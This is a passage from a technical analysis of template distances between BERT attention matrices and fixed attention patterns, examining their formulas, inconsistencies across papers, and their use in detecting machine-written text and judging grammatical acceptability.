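$$d = \sqrt{1 - \frac{2n}{n/k + kn}} = \sqrt{\frac{(k-1)^2}{k^2+1}}$$

This is the lowest distance any head can reach. It is 0 for one column, 0.45 for two and 0.90 for ten. So a head that attends only to the ten commas and full stops in a text scores about the same as one that gives 10% of its attention to the only full stop in a 128-token text and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens.

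In a 128-token text with ten punctuation marks, all 144 heads must have punctuation distances between 0.90 and 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly has a distance of 0.99. The distance depends heavily on how many marks the writer used, so a classifier that receives these distances can pick up punctuation habits even if no head has changed its behaviour. This matters especially for the deep layers, where Clark and colleagues found the heads that favour commas and full stops.

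A text with no commas or full stops, such as "I love you", has an empty punctuation template. No cell is marked, so m is 0 and every head has a distance of exactly 1. Kushnareva and colleagues mention that the template could be split into one for commas and one for full stops. This would reduce k but make empty templates much more common, since many short sentences contain no comma.

The [SEP] template has the same weakness when the input has two parts. The Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues used each had two [SEP] tokens, so even a head that attended only to [SEP] would have a distance of at least 0.45 from the full template. A single sentence has only one [SEP], so the problem disappears. The same head can therefore seem to attend much more to [SEP] when tested on single sentences than on pairs.

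The template can easily be rescaled so that each marked cell holds 1/k rather than 1. Every row then adds up to 1, and a head that divides its attention evenly among the marked columns has a distance of 0. The published formula and edge sets do not include this step, but if an implementation added it, the floor of 0.45 or 0.90 would drop to 0. A head that puts all its attention on one marked token, such as the last full stop, has a distance of √((k−1)/(k+1)) with either version of the template, which is 0.58 for two marked columns and 0.90 for ten. Whether such a head should count as a punctuation head is a matter of definition, and under the rescaled template it is at most a partial match.

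A threshold also removes the floor, but only if it is low enough. When a head gives 0.1 of its attention to each of ten punctuation marks, a threshold of 0.1 keeps exactly the edges in the template, so the distance is 0, a perfect match. A threshold of 0.2 removes every edge, so the distance is 1, no match. The weighted formula, which uses no threshold, gives 0.90. All three are defensible ways of applying the same definition.

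### Equal overlap, unequal distance

Two heads with the same overlap score can have quite different distances, because the distance also depends on how sharp their attention is. The table shows this for the [CLS] template in a text of 128 tokens. In one column, each token spreads the attention it doesn't give to [CLS] evenly over the other 127 tokens, while in the other column it gives all of that attention to a single token.

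| Attention to [CLS] | Distance, rest spread evenly | Distance, rest on one token |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Squaring gives large weights more influence. A remainder of 0.5 on a single token adds 0.25 to the squared norm of its row. The same remainder spread evenly over 127 tokens adds about 0.002.

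The difference can make a head that attends more to [CLS] appear further from the [CLS] template. A head that gives 40% of its attention to [CLS] and spreads the rest evenly has a distance of 0.56, while a head that gives 50% to [CLS] and 50% to one other token has a distance of 0.58.

The extra distance is reasonable if the aim is to describe the shape of the whole map. A head with half of its attention on a second token has a second pattern, and its map looks less like a single dark column than a map with a faint, even background does. But the extra distance is a distortion when measuring how much attention [CLS] receives, which the overlap score measures directly.

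Sharpness also depends on how a head distributes its attention from row to row. A head that gives all its attention to [CLS] for half of the tokens and all of it to some other token for the rest has an overlap score of 50% and a distance of 0.71. A head that always gives half to [CLS] and spreads the remainder has the same overlap score but a distance of 0.45. The distance therefore separates a head that switches between two patterns from one that blends a pattern with a diffuse background, which an average share of attention cannot do. However, the distance alone does not identify which kind of head produced it, because a head that gives about a quarter of its attention to [CLS] in every row and spreads the rest also has a distance of 0.71.

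For the same reason, a cut-off on average attention has no single equivalent in distance. In a long text, the 50% cut-off that Clark and colleagues used for positional heads corresponds to distances from about 0.45 to 0.71. A study that calls a head positional when its distance is below 0.5 would accept some heads just above the 50% cut-off and reject others.

### Differences between the papers

The 2021 formula is clear, but the descriptions around it leave open whether it was applied to thresholded graphs or to the attention maps themselves. Kushnareva and colleagues first define A as a matrix with 1 for every edge and 0 elsewhere, which fits a thresholded graph. (They call it an incidence matrix, but the usual term in graph theory is adjacency matrix.) They then give a separate formula "for the unweighted graphs", which would be unnecessary if all the graphs were unweighted. They also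 describe the distances as features of the attention maps and name no threshold for them, whereas they explicitly calculate edges and cycles at a series of thresholds.

Later work suggests that the distance is computed on weighted attention matrices. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev, 2023) uses template distances, among other features, to predict when a BERT classifier is likely to be wrong. It describes the distance as the Frobenius norm of the difference between the attention matrix and the pattern's matrix. *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova, 2023), a study of acceptability in Russian and English, also compares attention matrices with patterns and mentions thresholds only for the graph features. It uses the code that Kushnareva and colleagues released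 to calculate its features, so its description is also evidence about the 2021 distances. The weighted reading is therefore more likely, and it is the reading under which the floor for multi-column templates matters.

The papers also differ on the denominator. Kostenok and colleagues don't mention one, and without one the distance would grow with the length of the text. The distance between even attention and the [CLS] template would be √(n−1), which is 2 for five tokens and 11.3 for 128, so a classifier could infer the length of the text almost directly. They say they follow the 2021 method, so they may have left the normalisation out of a short description.

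Cherniavskii and colleagues write that they divide by "the sum of their norms". The 2021 denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared norms, which is smaller whenever both matrices are non-zero. With the literal version, the worked example's distances would be 0.24 for the previous token, 0.54 for [CLS] and 0.69 for both [SEP] and the next token. The scale would also lose its fixed upper end. For example, a head that gave all its attention to one token other than [CLS] would be at a distance of 0.71 from the [CLS] template, despite having no overlap with it. Cherniavskii and colleagues probably worded the description loosely rather than changed the method, because in the notes to their code they refer readers to the 2021 project for calculating the features.

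The set of templates changes too. Kostenok and colleagues mention [SEP] when they introduce the patterns, but list only five distances as features: to the previous, current and next token, to the classification token and to punctuation marks. Proskurina and colleagues mention attention to "the last [SEP]" rather than to every [SEP]. The two are the same for a single sentence but not for a sentence pair, where a head that divides its attention evenly between the two [SEP] tokens has a distance of 0.58 from a template that marks only the last one and 0.45 from one that marks both. Proskurina and colleagues also call the templates identity matrices, but only the current-token template is one, with ones on the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

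The direction of the edges is the discrepancy most likely to cause an error in a new implementation. Kushnareva and colleagues first describe the entry in row i, column j as the weight of input j in output i, so the rows are the attending tokens. When they introduce attention maps, they describe the same cell as the relation of token i to the output for token j, which reverses the roles. Their previous-token template marks the cells (i+1, i), which is correct only under the first description. They also say the diagonal pattern reflects how each token's meaning depends on its left context, and this supports the same reading.

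Under the second description, the previous-token and next-token templates would swap places, and the resulting numbers would look normal. A reversed [CLS] template is easier to detect. It would mark the first row instead of the first column, and since every row of attention weights sums to 1, m would be 1 for every head on every text. With 128 tokens, all distances would then fall between 0.992 and 0.996. With a correctly oriented template, a head that puts half of its attention on [CLS] has a distance of 0.71 or less, so one such head is enough to establish the matrix's orientation.

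## Detecting machine-written text from template distances

Kushnareva and colleagues tested their template distances on texts generated by three language models from 2019. People wrote half the texts in each dataset, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one dataset, the distances alone gave 85.4% accuracy, close to what fine-tuning all of BERT achieved. On the other two datasets, no method in the study got above 64%.

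### The pipeline

The method runs the first 128 tokens of each text through BERT's base model, which need not be related to the model that wrote the text. The resulting attention matrices hold about 2.36 million weights, which the method reduces to the 720 template distances. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, turns these distances into a probability that a machine wrote the text:

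$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_{h=1}^{144}\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_{hk}\,d_{hk}\right)}$$

Here $d_{hk}$ is the distance between head h's attention matrix and template k, $w_{hk}$ is a coefficient and b is a constant. Training adjusts the coefficients and the constant but not BERT.

Kushnareva and colleagues computed two other groups of features from the same matrices. The topological features are the numbers of edges, connected pieces and cycles in each head's attention graph at a series of thresholds. Each piece or cycle also has a "bar", the span between the thresholds at which it appears and disappears. The barcode features are the sum, mean, variance and similar statistics of the bars' lengths.

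The three datasets differ in almost every respect.

| | WebText | Amazon reviews | RealNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | Web texts gathered through Reddit | Product reviews | News articles |
| Generator | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on reviews | GROVER, a generator of fake news |
| Sampling | Pure | Pure | Top-p |
| Training texts | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
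| Test texts | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Vocabulary, human / machine | 220,000 / 532,000 | 47,000 / 49,000 | 98,000 / 75,000 |

In pure sampling, the generator draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it sometimes draws a very unlikely one. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens.

### Accuracy on the three datasets

| Method | WebText | Amazon reviews | RealNews |
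|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase frequencies | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Linear classifier on BERT's [CLS] vector | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Acceptability score from BERT's word probabilities | 78.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Template distances | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Barcode features | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Topological features | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| All three feature groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

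On WebText, the template distances achieved about nine tenths of fine-tuned BERT's advantage over guessing. The linear classifier on the [CLS] vector is a fairer comparison because it also leaves BERT unchanged and has about as many inputs (768). It scored eight points lower than the distances. A few numbers per head can therefore capture most of the usable signal in this dataset, including some that a linear classifier misses in the final [CLS] vector.

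The distance-based classifier misclassified nearly four in ten texts on the other two datasets. Its accuracy on the Amazon reviews was 0.9 points higher than fine-tuned BERT's, but with 8,000 test texts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about one point either way, so the difference is no real evidence that it works better.

Both datasets would be hard for most detectors. Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI (a different Clark from the BERT study) released a word-frequency detector that, when the models used pure sampling, detected text from GPT-2 small with 88.29% accuracy and text from GPT-2 XL with only 74.31%. When GPT-2 XL sampled only from its 40 most likely tokens (top-k sampling), fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on Amazon reviews cut the detection rate from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of that drop came from the reviews being shorter.

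Cutting the RealNews articles to 128 tokens probably explains part of the low accuracy. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021), in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, got 69.0% from word frequencies on whole GROVER articles, whereas Kushnareva and colleagues got 56.9% on shortened ones. Fröhling and Zubiaga also had 60% more training texts, so length may not explain the whole difference.

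Combining the three feature groups added less than one point to the best single group on any dataset, which suggests that the groups carry much the same information. One barcode feature, the total length of the bars for connected pieces, gave 82% on WebText by itself. Kushnareva and colleagues show that this total equals 128 minus the weight of the maximum spanning tree, the heaviest set of edges that connects all the tokens without forming a loop. Attention was more concentrated on this tree in human-written texts and more evenly spread over all the edges in machine-written texts.

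A perfect previous-token head forms a chain and a perfect [CLS] head forms a star, but both have the heaviest possible tree, with 127 edges of weight 1, so the tree's weight cannot distinguish them. The template distances can, but they scored only 3.4 points higher. Much of their success on WebText may therefore come from how concentrated the attention is, and less from its shape.

### Punctuation, length and unusual words

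The distances vary with a text's length and number of punctuation marks even when the heads behave the same, so the classifier might be detecting differences in these surface properties.

Length can explain little of the WebText result. The machine-written texts averaged 515 tokens with a standard deviation of 322, and the human ones averaged 593 with a standard deviation of 177, so more of the machine texts were probably shorter than 128 tokens. If the lengths followed a bell curve, about 12% of the machine texts and under 1% of the human ones would be that short, and a classifier that labeled only those short texts machine-written would be right about 56% of the time.

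Punctuation is harder to rule out. Fröhling and Zubiaga trained neural networks on simple measurements of texts from GPT-2 small and GROVER. Punctuation and paragraph features alone gave 69.6% on GPT-2 small and 58.6% on GROVER. Plain counts of characters, syllables, words and sentences gave 82.2% and 60.2%. The same counts in relative terms, which don't simply measure total length, gave 79.2% and 58.7%.

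These networks used whole texts and, for GPT-2 small, half a million training examples. The same features would do worse on 128 tokens, since Clark, Radford and Wu found that accuracy was about 15% lower on documents of 500 characters. Punctuation alone is therefore unlikely to account for the 85.4% on WebText, although a mixture of punctuation, sentence length and word length could account for much of it. On RealNews, where the distances gave 62.3% accuracy, punctuation could explain most of the small advantage over guessing.

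A direct test would be to drop the 144 punctuation distances and retrain, or to give logistic regression only the number of commas and full stops in the same 128 tokens. Kushnareva and colleagues report neither test, nor a separate accuracy for any of the five templates.

Odd strings in the machine texts may be another cue. In WebText, these texts contain more than twice as many different words as the human ones, a gap absent from the other two datasets. Pure sampling from a small model produces many odd strings, which BERT's tokenizer breaks into fragments. Heads that attend to neighbouring tokens may well behave differently on fragments than on whole words. The poor result for word frequencies (68.1%) doesn't rule this out, because a word-frequency classifier learns nothing from a string that occurs only once.

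Outright junk in the data is a less likely explanation. Fröhling and Zubiaga noticed that many of the human and GPT-2 texts were website menus, error messages, source code or gibberish. After they filtered out about a quarter of each, their accuracy on GPT-2 small rose from 89.7% to 93.0%.

### Larger generators and other sampling methods

Kushnareva and colleagues also trained their classifiers on GPT-2 small and tested them on texts from the three larger versions of GPT-2. The classifier based on topological features lost the least accuracy as the generator grew, though it had started slightly below fine-tuned BERT on GPT-2 small. Kushnareva and colleagues give these results only in a chart, without exact accuracies. They conclude that the structural differences between human and machine text are common to models of different sizes.

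That conclusion covers one family of models and one sampling method. Fröhling and Zubiaga's feature-based classifier was also trained on GPT-2 small with pure sampling, and its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 72.8% on GPT-2 XL with the same sampling. When GPT-2 XL used top-k sampling, accuracy was 47.1%, worse than guessing.

Clark, Radford and Wu's measurements suggest why a detector trained on one sampling method can fail on another. Compared with human text, a language model assigns lower probability to text generated by pure sampling but higher probability to text generated by top-k sampling. A detector that has learned from pure samples to treat improbable wording as a sign of a machine will therefore tend to label top-k text as human and human text as machine-written. Attention features might avoid this problem, but the 2021 transfer test used only pure sampling, so it could not show whether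 they do.

### Which heads matter

The head-by-head analysis in the 2021 study leaves out the template distances. Kushnareva and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each head's topological and barcode features to predict properties of sentences from SentEval, a standard set of tests for such properties. They compared these features with the head's ordinary output.

Sentence length was easiest to recover from the graph features of layer 1 and a few heads in later layers. The depth of the syntax tree (how many levels of phrases are nested) was recoverable mainly from the barcode features of layers 5 to 9. On most tasks about meaning, the graph features did much worse than the heads' ordinary output.

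The sensitivity to length adds to the suspicion that surface properties help these features detect machine text. However, the tests concerned sentence properties rather than authorship, so they don't show which heads helped with detection, even for the two groups they covered. There is no evidence about individual heads for the template distances.

The trained classifier's coefficients could be misleading about which heads help detect machine-written text. All 144 punctuation distances tend to rise and fall together with the number of punctuation marks in a text, so logistic regression can spread one signal over many heads or assign it almost arbitrarily to a few. Training on one head's five distances at a time would give clearer evidence.

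### Attention-based detectors since 2021

More recent detectors tend to use attention without the templates. In *Can attention detect AI-generated text?*, Wang, Xu and Ren (2025) compared attention weights with Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. The weights for machine text followed the law more closely than the weights for human text. Their detector reached 99.24% on HC3, a set of answers written by people and by ChatGPT.

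HC3 is an easy test, though. *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) reports 96.85% on it for an attention-based method and 98.40% for a method that uses only word probabilities. The attention-based method averages the attention matrices of all heads and layers and feeds the resulting map to a small image classifier. Some small local patterns in these maps are more common in human text and others in machine text, but the averaging makes it impossible to trace them to particular heads.

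On a harder dataset, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of four generators, using attention from a model in the same family as the generator. Accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 99.0%. A detector trained on a mixture of generators reached only about 72%, on test sets where always answering "machine" would have given about 67%. That small difference understates its usefulness, since it caught 57% to 59% of the machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. On an outside dataset with equal numbers of human and machine texts, accuracy was 66.4%.

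The generators in these experiments include GPT-2 XL, Llama 2, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT, so even this 2026 study does not show how well attention features detect text from current models. High scores on older datasets also call for caution, because every detection dataset examined in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) failed at least one quality check.

Other methods already detect recent machine-written text very well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked current models whether a person or an AI wrote a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the task, also identified 97% and flagged none of the human texts. Neither result relies on attention features, so accuracy alone is now a weak reason to use template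 distances for detection.

Researchers have also used attention features to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. *CodeTD* (2026) looks for hallucinated code using features from every head's attention graph, plus the average of the matrix diagonal, which is the overlap score for the current-token template. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) examines average attention to the previous token in two layers for ten correct and ten incorrect answers. Some heads attended more to the previous token when the answer was correct, but averaging over all heads largely hid the difference.

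## Judging grammatical acceptability from template distances

In 2022, Cherniavskii and colleagues used the same feature pipeline to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable to speakers of their language. They also examined which features their classifier relied on, providing evidence about particular templates that the machine-text study lacks. Later work by Proskurina and colleagues on Russian and English, and by AlMarri on much simpler attention statistics, helps us judge how much the templates add.

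### The task and its score

English speakers accept "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and reject "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", even if they can't name the rule the second breaks. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains about 10,700 English sentences from linguistics publications, each with the original author's verdict on whether it is acceptable. People don't always agree on these verdicts, and Proskurina and colleagues list an average agreement rate of 0.86. Evaluation sentences are "in domain" if they come from the same publications as the training sentences, and "out of domain" otherwise.

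About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepts everything is right about 70% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts, and TN is the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences that it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences that it rejects. The score is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the labels, and −1 when every prediction is wrong.

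AlMarri gives the counts for a fine-tuned BERT on 497 out-of-domain sentences. It accepted 309 of the 339 acceptable sentences and rejected 94 of the 158 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 81.1%, and its MCC is

$$\frac{309 \times 94 - 64 \times 30}{\sqrt{373 \times 339 \times 158 \times 124}} = 0.545$$

Accepting everything would give 68.2% accuracy on these sentences. The MCC formula would then divide zero by zero, which counts as 0 by convention.

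### English, Italian and Swedish

Cherniavskii and colleagues trained logistic regression on the template distances, graph counts and barcode features of every head. They call this classifier "BERT + TDA", for topological data analysis, but its inputs are only the attention features, not BERT's own predictions. They compared it with BERT in two conditions, one with BERT fine-tuned for acceptability and one with BERT frozen and only a linear layer trained on its output. The table gives the MCC for each.

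| Evaluation set | Fine-tuned BERT | Its attention features | Frozen BERT | Its attention features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, in domain | 0.580 | 0.725 | 0.037 | 0.420 |
| English, out of domain | 0.536 | 0.565 | 0.082 | 0.420 |
| Italian, development | 0.351 | 0.597 | 0.032 | 0.478 |
| Italian, test | 0.382 | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.352 |
| Swedish, development | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.183 | 0.243 |
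| Swedish, test | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.188 | 0.289 |

The frozen English model gives the clearest evidence that pre-training alone makes attention differ between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A linear layer on the model's output is almost useless for judging acceptability, but a classifier based on its attention matrices is fairly good.

After fine-tuning, the English gain is large in domain but only 0.029 out of domain, which is weak evidence of improvement on 516 sentences. When AlMarri compared two classifiers on nearly the same out-of-domain set, the difference between their scores had a margin of error of about 0.07. In Swedish, the attention features of the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the model itself. The Swedish sentences come from language learners and contain wrong word choices and faulty word forms, which Cherniavskii and colleagues suspect their features may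 miss.

These gains were measured with all three feature groups combined. The paper reports no classifier trained on the template distances alone, or on the other two groups together without them. It reports one trained on a single barcode feature per head, the average bar length, which scored 0.635 in domain and 0.542 out of domain with the fine-tuned English model. That feature doesn't use templates, and it accounts for over a third of the in-domain gain.

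The study's best-known result did not use templates either. With scoring rules based only on barcodes, a small group of heads reached 88.9% accuracy on BLiMP, a test in which the method must choose the acceptable sentence from a pair. People scored 88.6%.

### The contribution of each template

To find out what the English classifier relied on, Cherniavskii and colleagues first had to deal with correlated features. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between sentences as one weighted sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. They kept 100 components and trained a new logistic regression on them.

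They then computed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the classifier's output for one sentence. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its actual value becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. For a linear classifier with independent inputs, this reduces to

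$$\phi_k = w_k\,(z_k - \bar{z}_k)$$

where $z_k$ is component k's value for the sentence, $\bar{z}_k$ its average over sentences and $w_k$ its coefficient. Averaging the absolute values over many sentences shows how strongly a component influences the verdicts, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

One component dominates, with a mean of 3.179. It contains the number of edges, the number of connected pieces, and the average number of edges per token in the last layer's graphs. The number of cycles in the same heads' graphs comes second, at 0.601. Template distances first appear in third place.

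| Mean Shapley value | Distances in the component | Layers | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.442 | All templates except the comma | Lower and middle | All the phenomena examined |
| 0.278 | [CLS] and next token | Not given | Words such as "any" and "ever", verb arguments, complement clauses |
| 0.243 | Various, mixed with graph features | Middle | "Any" and "ever" again, infinitive clauses, comparatives |
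| 0.216 | Comma | Lower | Questions and sentence-level syntax |
| 0.216 | "First token" | Mostly 4 to 10 | Passives and phrases with "by" |
| Below 0.05 (two components) | Full stop | Not given | None |

If these values are in log-odds, the usual scale for logistic regression, a shift of 0.442 moves a probability from 50% to 61%, while a shift of 3.179 moves it from 50% to 96%. The distances therefore affect borderline sentences and seldom change a judgment based on the graph counts.

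The full-stop components have large eigenvalues, so they capture much of the variation between sentences, but they hardly affect the verdicts. Empty punctuation templates probably explain this, because they make all 144 full-stop distances jump together depending on how the sentence ends. Principal component analysis readily detects such joint changes, but a final full stop has little to do with grammar. The comma component may likewise partly indicate whether the sentence has a comma.

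The analysis also describes a weaker classifier than the one with the headline score. With 100 components, its MCC is 0.632 in domain and 0.558 out of domain. Cherniavskii and colleagues call this comparable to the original 0.725 and 0.565, but nearly two thirds of the in-domain gain over BERT is lost. The features lost in compression may include template distances that mattered more or less than the Shapley values suggest.

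They also trained classifiers on only the most important components. With the last-layer graph counts alone, the classifiers scored 0.609 in domain and 0.482 out of domain. Adding the next five components raised these scores to 0.615 and 0.541. Only two of the five consist of template distances, and the others contain cycles, further graph counts and sentence length, so the distances account for at most part of the 0.059 gain out of domain.

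### Are "[CLS]" and "first token" the same template?

The components include "[CLS]" in one place and "first token" in another, although BERT's first token is always [CLS] and the [CLS] template of Kushnareva and colleagues marks the first column. The 2022 paper's main text also distinguishes the two, describing attention to [CLS] as important for several phenomena and attention to the first token as among the least important features.

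This result shows that the [CLS] and "first token" features are not identical. If every [CLS] distance had an exact copy labelled "first token", any component that captures variation would weight both equally, so neither could appear without the other. Either the two labels refer to the same template measured in different heads, or "first token" means something else, such as the first word after [CLS].

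The surviving evidence favours treating attention to [CLS] and attention to the first token as one template. The 2022 method section lists [CLS] but no separate first-token pattern, and the 2021 paper, whose code Cherniavskii and colleagues point to, lists no separate first-token pattern either. In *BERT-TDA*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user iproskurina describes attention to "the first token [CLS]" as a single pattern for an English model from the 2023 study.

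The sizes of the feature files in *tda-bert-en-cola*, also by iproskurina, fit this too. The file of template distances for the 8,551 training sentences takes up 69 MB. With 144 heads and eight bytes per number, that is

$$\frac{69{,}000{,}000}{8{,}551 \times 144 \times 8} \approx 7$$

distances per head. The files for the smaller evaluation sets give seven as well. Previous, current and next token, [CLS], [SEP], comma and full stop make exactly seven, with no room for a separate first-token template. The files come from the later study, so this isn't proof about the earlier one.

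Most likely, both components contain [CLS] distances, but from different groups of heads. If so, the contrast in the paper's main text is about which heads attend to [CLS], and it is small, with mean Shapley values of 0.278 and 0.216.

### Russian and English

Proskurina and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with RuCoLA, a Russian counterpart to CoLA that also includes sentences written by language models. They added two graph features. Chordality records whether every loop of more than three edges has another edge joining two of its tokens, and the matching number is the largest number of edges that share no token. They used both BERT and the large version of RoBERTa, a model of the same type. Each cell gives the MCC in domain, then out of domain.

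| Fine-tuned model | Model alone | 2021 features | With the two new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian BERT | 0.420 / 0.438 | 0.440 / 0.447 | 0.478 / 0.440 |
| Russian RoBERTa | 0.530 / 0.530 | 0.581 / 0.584 | 0.594 / 0.558 |
| English BERT | 0.634 / 0.561 | 0.649 / 0.548 | 0.726 / 0.556 |
| English RoBERTa | 0.692 / 0.637 | 0.680 / 0.620 | 0.695 / 0.604 |

For English BERT, the feature set that includes the template distances adds only 0.015 in domain. The two new features, which don't involve templates, add the other 0.077. Out of domain, the attention features of both English models do slightly worse than the models themselves. On CoLA's separate out-of-domain test set, English BERT scored 0.509 and its features 0.469. Russian RoBERTa is the exception, with a gain of about 0.05 on both sets from the 2021 features. The in-domain scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers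 chose the number of components and the classifier's other settings to maximise them.

The attention classifiers caught more of the unacceptable sentences. For Russian BERT, the classifier detected 53.9% of faulty word forms, up from 20.0%, and 76.6% of syntactic errors, up from 55.7%. But it accepted only 80.6% of acceptable sentences, down from 92.1%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from rejecting sentences more readily, which explains why the MCC barely changed.

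Proskurina and colleagues compared each layer's features before and after fine-tuning. In Russian BERT the difference grows steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while in English BERT most of it appears in the last four layers. A standard comparison of the attention weights showed little change in the lower six layers, but the features there did change somewhat. The feature comparison pools all the features, so it gives no separate result for the template distances.

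The study also measures change as one minus the correlation between a feature's values before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning brought a head 0.2 closer to the [CLS] template on every sentence, the correlation would still be perfect and the measure would show no change. The study therefore can't show whether fine-tuning moves heads towards templates or away from them.

The English result fits the 2022 component analysis. The dominant graph counts came from the last layer, where fine-tuning changes BERT most. The main group of template distances came from lower and middle layers, where fine-tuning changes English BERT least, so these distances may mostly reflect attention that BERT learned in pre-training.

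On individual sentences, Proskurina and colleagues found template distances useful for word-level errors in Russian, including spelling, punctuation and agreement. This may be because the tokenizer splits misspelled words into fragments, although the study did not test this. For more complicated errors, the graph and barcode features contributed equally.

Only one of their printed examples involves a single head's template distance. The sentence means roughly "Yesterday at two o'clock the shop is closed", with a form of "close" that doesn't fit the time expression. The most important feature for this sentence is the distance between head 0 of layer 11 and the [CLS] template. Layer 11 is probably the last layer, since the head numbers start at 0. Their example of a spelling error depends on a count of cycles.

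These examples need caution because the method multiplies a feature's value by its weight in the classifier. Most template distances are well above 0, so a distance that is 0.9 on every sentence could get a large contribution each time, even though it would not help separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Subtracting each feature's average first, as the Shapley formula does, would avoid this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

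They also found that attention tends to concentrate on one token, usually the main verb, in acceptable sentences and is more even in unacceptable ones. No template marks the main verb, but this concentration can still raise the distances to the existing templates.

### Four simple statistics

In November 2026, AlMarri asked whether elaborate attention features beat simple ones. The study used one English BERT model fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, and removed evaluation sentences that also occurred in the training set. From each head it took four averages:

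- entropy, which measures how widely each token spreads its attention
- diagonal attention, the weight each token gives itself
- maximum attention, the largest weight in each row
- asymmetry, the difference between the weights in the two directions for each pair of tokens

This gives 576 numbers per sentence. The alternative was a topological summary of 1,440 numbers, ten per head. As the cut-off loosens, separate tokens join into connected pieces, and the summary describes the cut-offs at which they join. The table shows the MCC with 95% intervals.

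| Classifier | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Topological summary | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
| Four statistics per head | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |
| Sentence length | 0 | 0 |

Out of domain, the summary is clearly worse than BERT. It also scores 0.070 lower than the four statistics, but that difference is borderline, with an interval from −0.140 to 0.001. The intervals assume that sentences are independent, but the 497 out-of-domain sentences come from six publications, one of which supplied 210. When AlMarri resampled whole publications, BERT's interval widened to between 0.290 and 0.673.

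The length result is useful because template distances depend on length. CoLA's evaluation sentences run from 5 to 36 tokens, and over that range the [CLS] distance of a head with perfectly even attention rises from 0.82 to 0.97. A linear classifier given only the length accepted every sentence, so length alone does not separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences on this dataset. Length could still help in combination with other features, and it had its own component in the 2022 analysis, at 0.274.

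AlMarri did not test template distances, but one of the four statistics, mean diagonal attention, is the overlap score for the current-token template. Write c for this score and q for the squared norm of the attention matrix divided by the number of tokens. The template distance is then

$$d = \sqrt{1 - \frac{2c}{1+q}}$$

q must lie between u² and u, where u is the mean maximum attention. A head with c = 0.2 and u = 0.5 must therefore have a current-token distance between 0.82 and 0.86, so these two simple statistics nearly determine one of the seven distances.

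The four statistics do not determine any of the other template distances. On five tokens, a perfect previous-token head has zero entropy, a mean maximum of 1, a diagonal average of 0.2 (because the first token attends to itself) and an asymmetry of 0.32. A perfect next-token, [CLS] or [SEP] head has the same four values. The statistics nonetheless scored 0.508, which suggests that a classifier can judge acceptability fairly well without direct information about which tokens a head attends to. This may be partly because the classifier receives separate inputs for each head. If a head always favours [SEP], the classifier can learn what a change in that head's sharpness implies without a feature that identifies [SEP].

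### What averaging the two directions removes

The topological summary has less information about direction than the four statistics. Before looking for connected pieces, AlMarri averages the two weights between each pair of tokens. On three tokens, the perfect previous-token and next-token heads become:

```
previous-token     averaged           next-token         averaged
1   0   0          1    0.5  0        0   1   0          0    0.5  0
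1   0   0          0.5  0    0.5      0   0   1          0.5  0    0.5
0   1   0          0    0.5  0        0   0   1          0    0.5  1
```

Exchanging rows and columns turns one template into the other, except on the diagonal, where the first token of one head and the last token of the other attend to themselves. The averaged matrices therefore differ only on the diagonal. The summary ignores the diagonal, so it is identical for both heads.

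Template distances computed after this averaging step would also be worse at distinguishing previous-token heads from next-token heads. On five tokens, a perfect previous-token head has a distance of 0.33 from the previous-token template and 1 from the next-token template. After averaging, both distances are 0.65.

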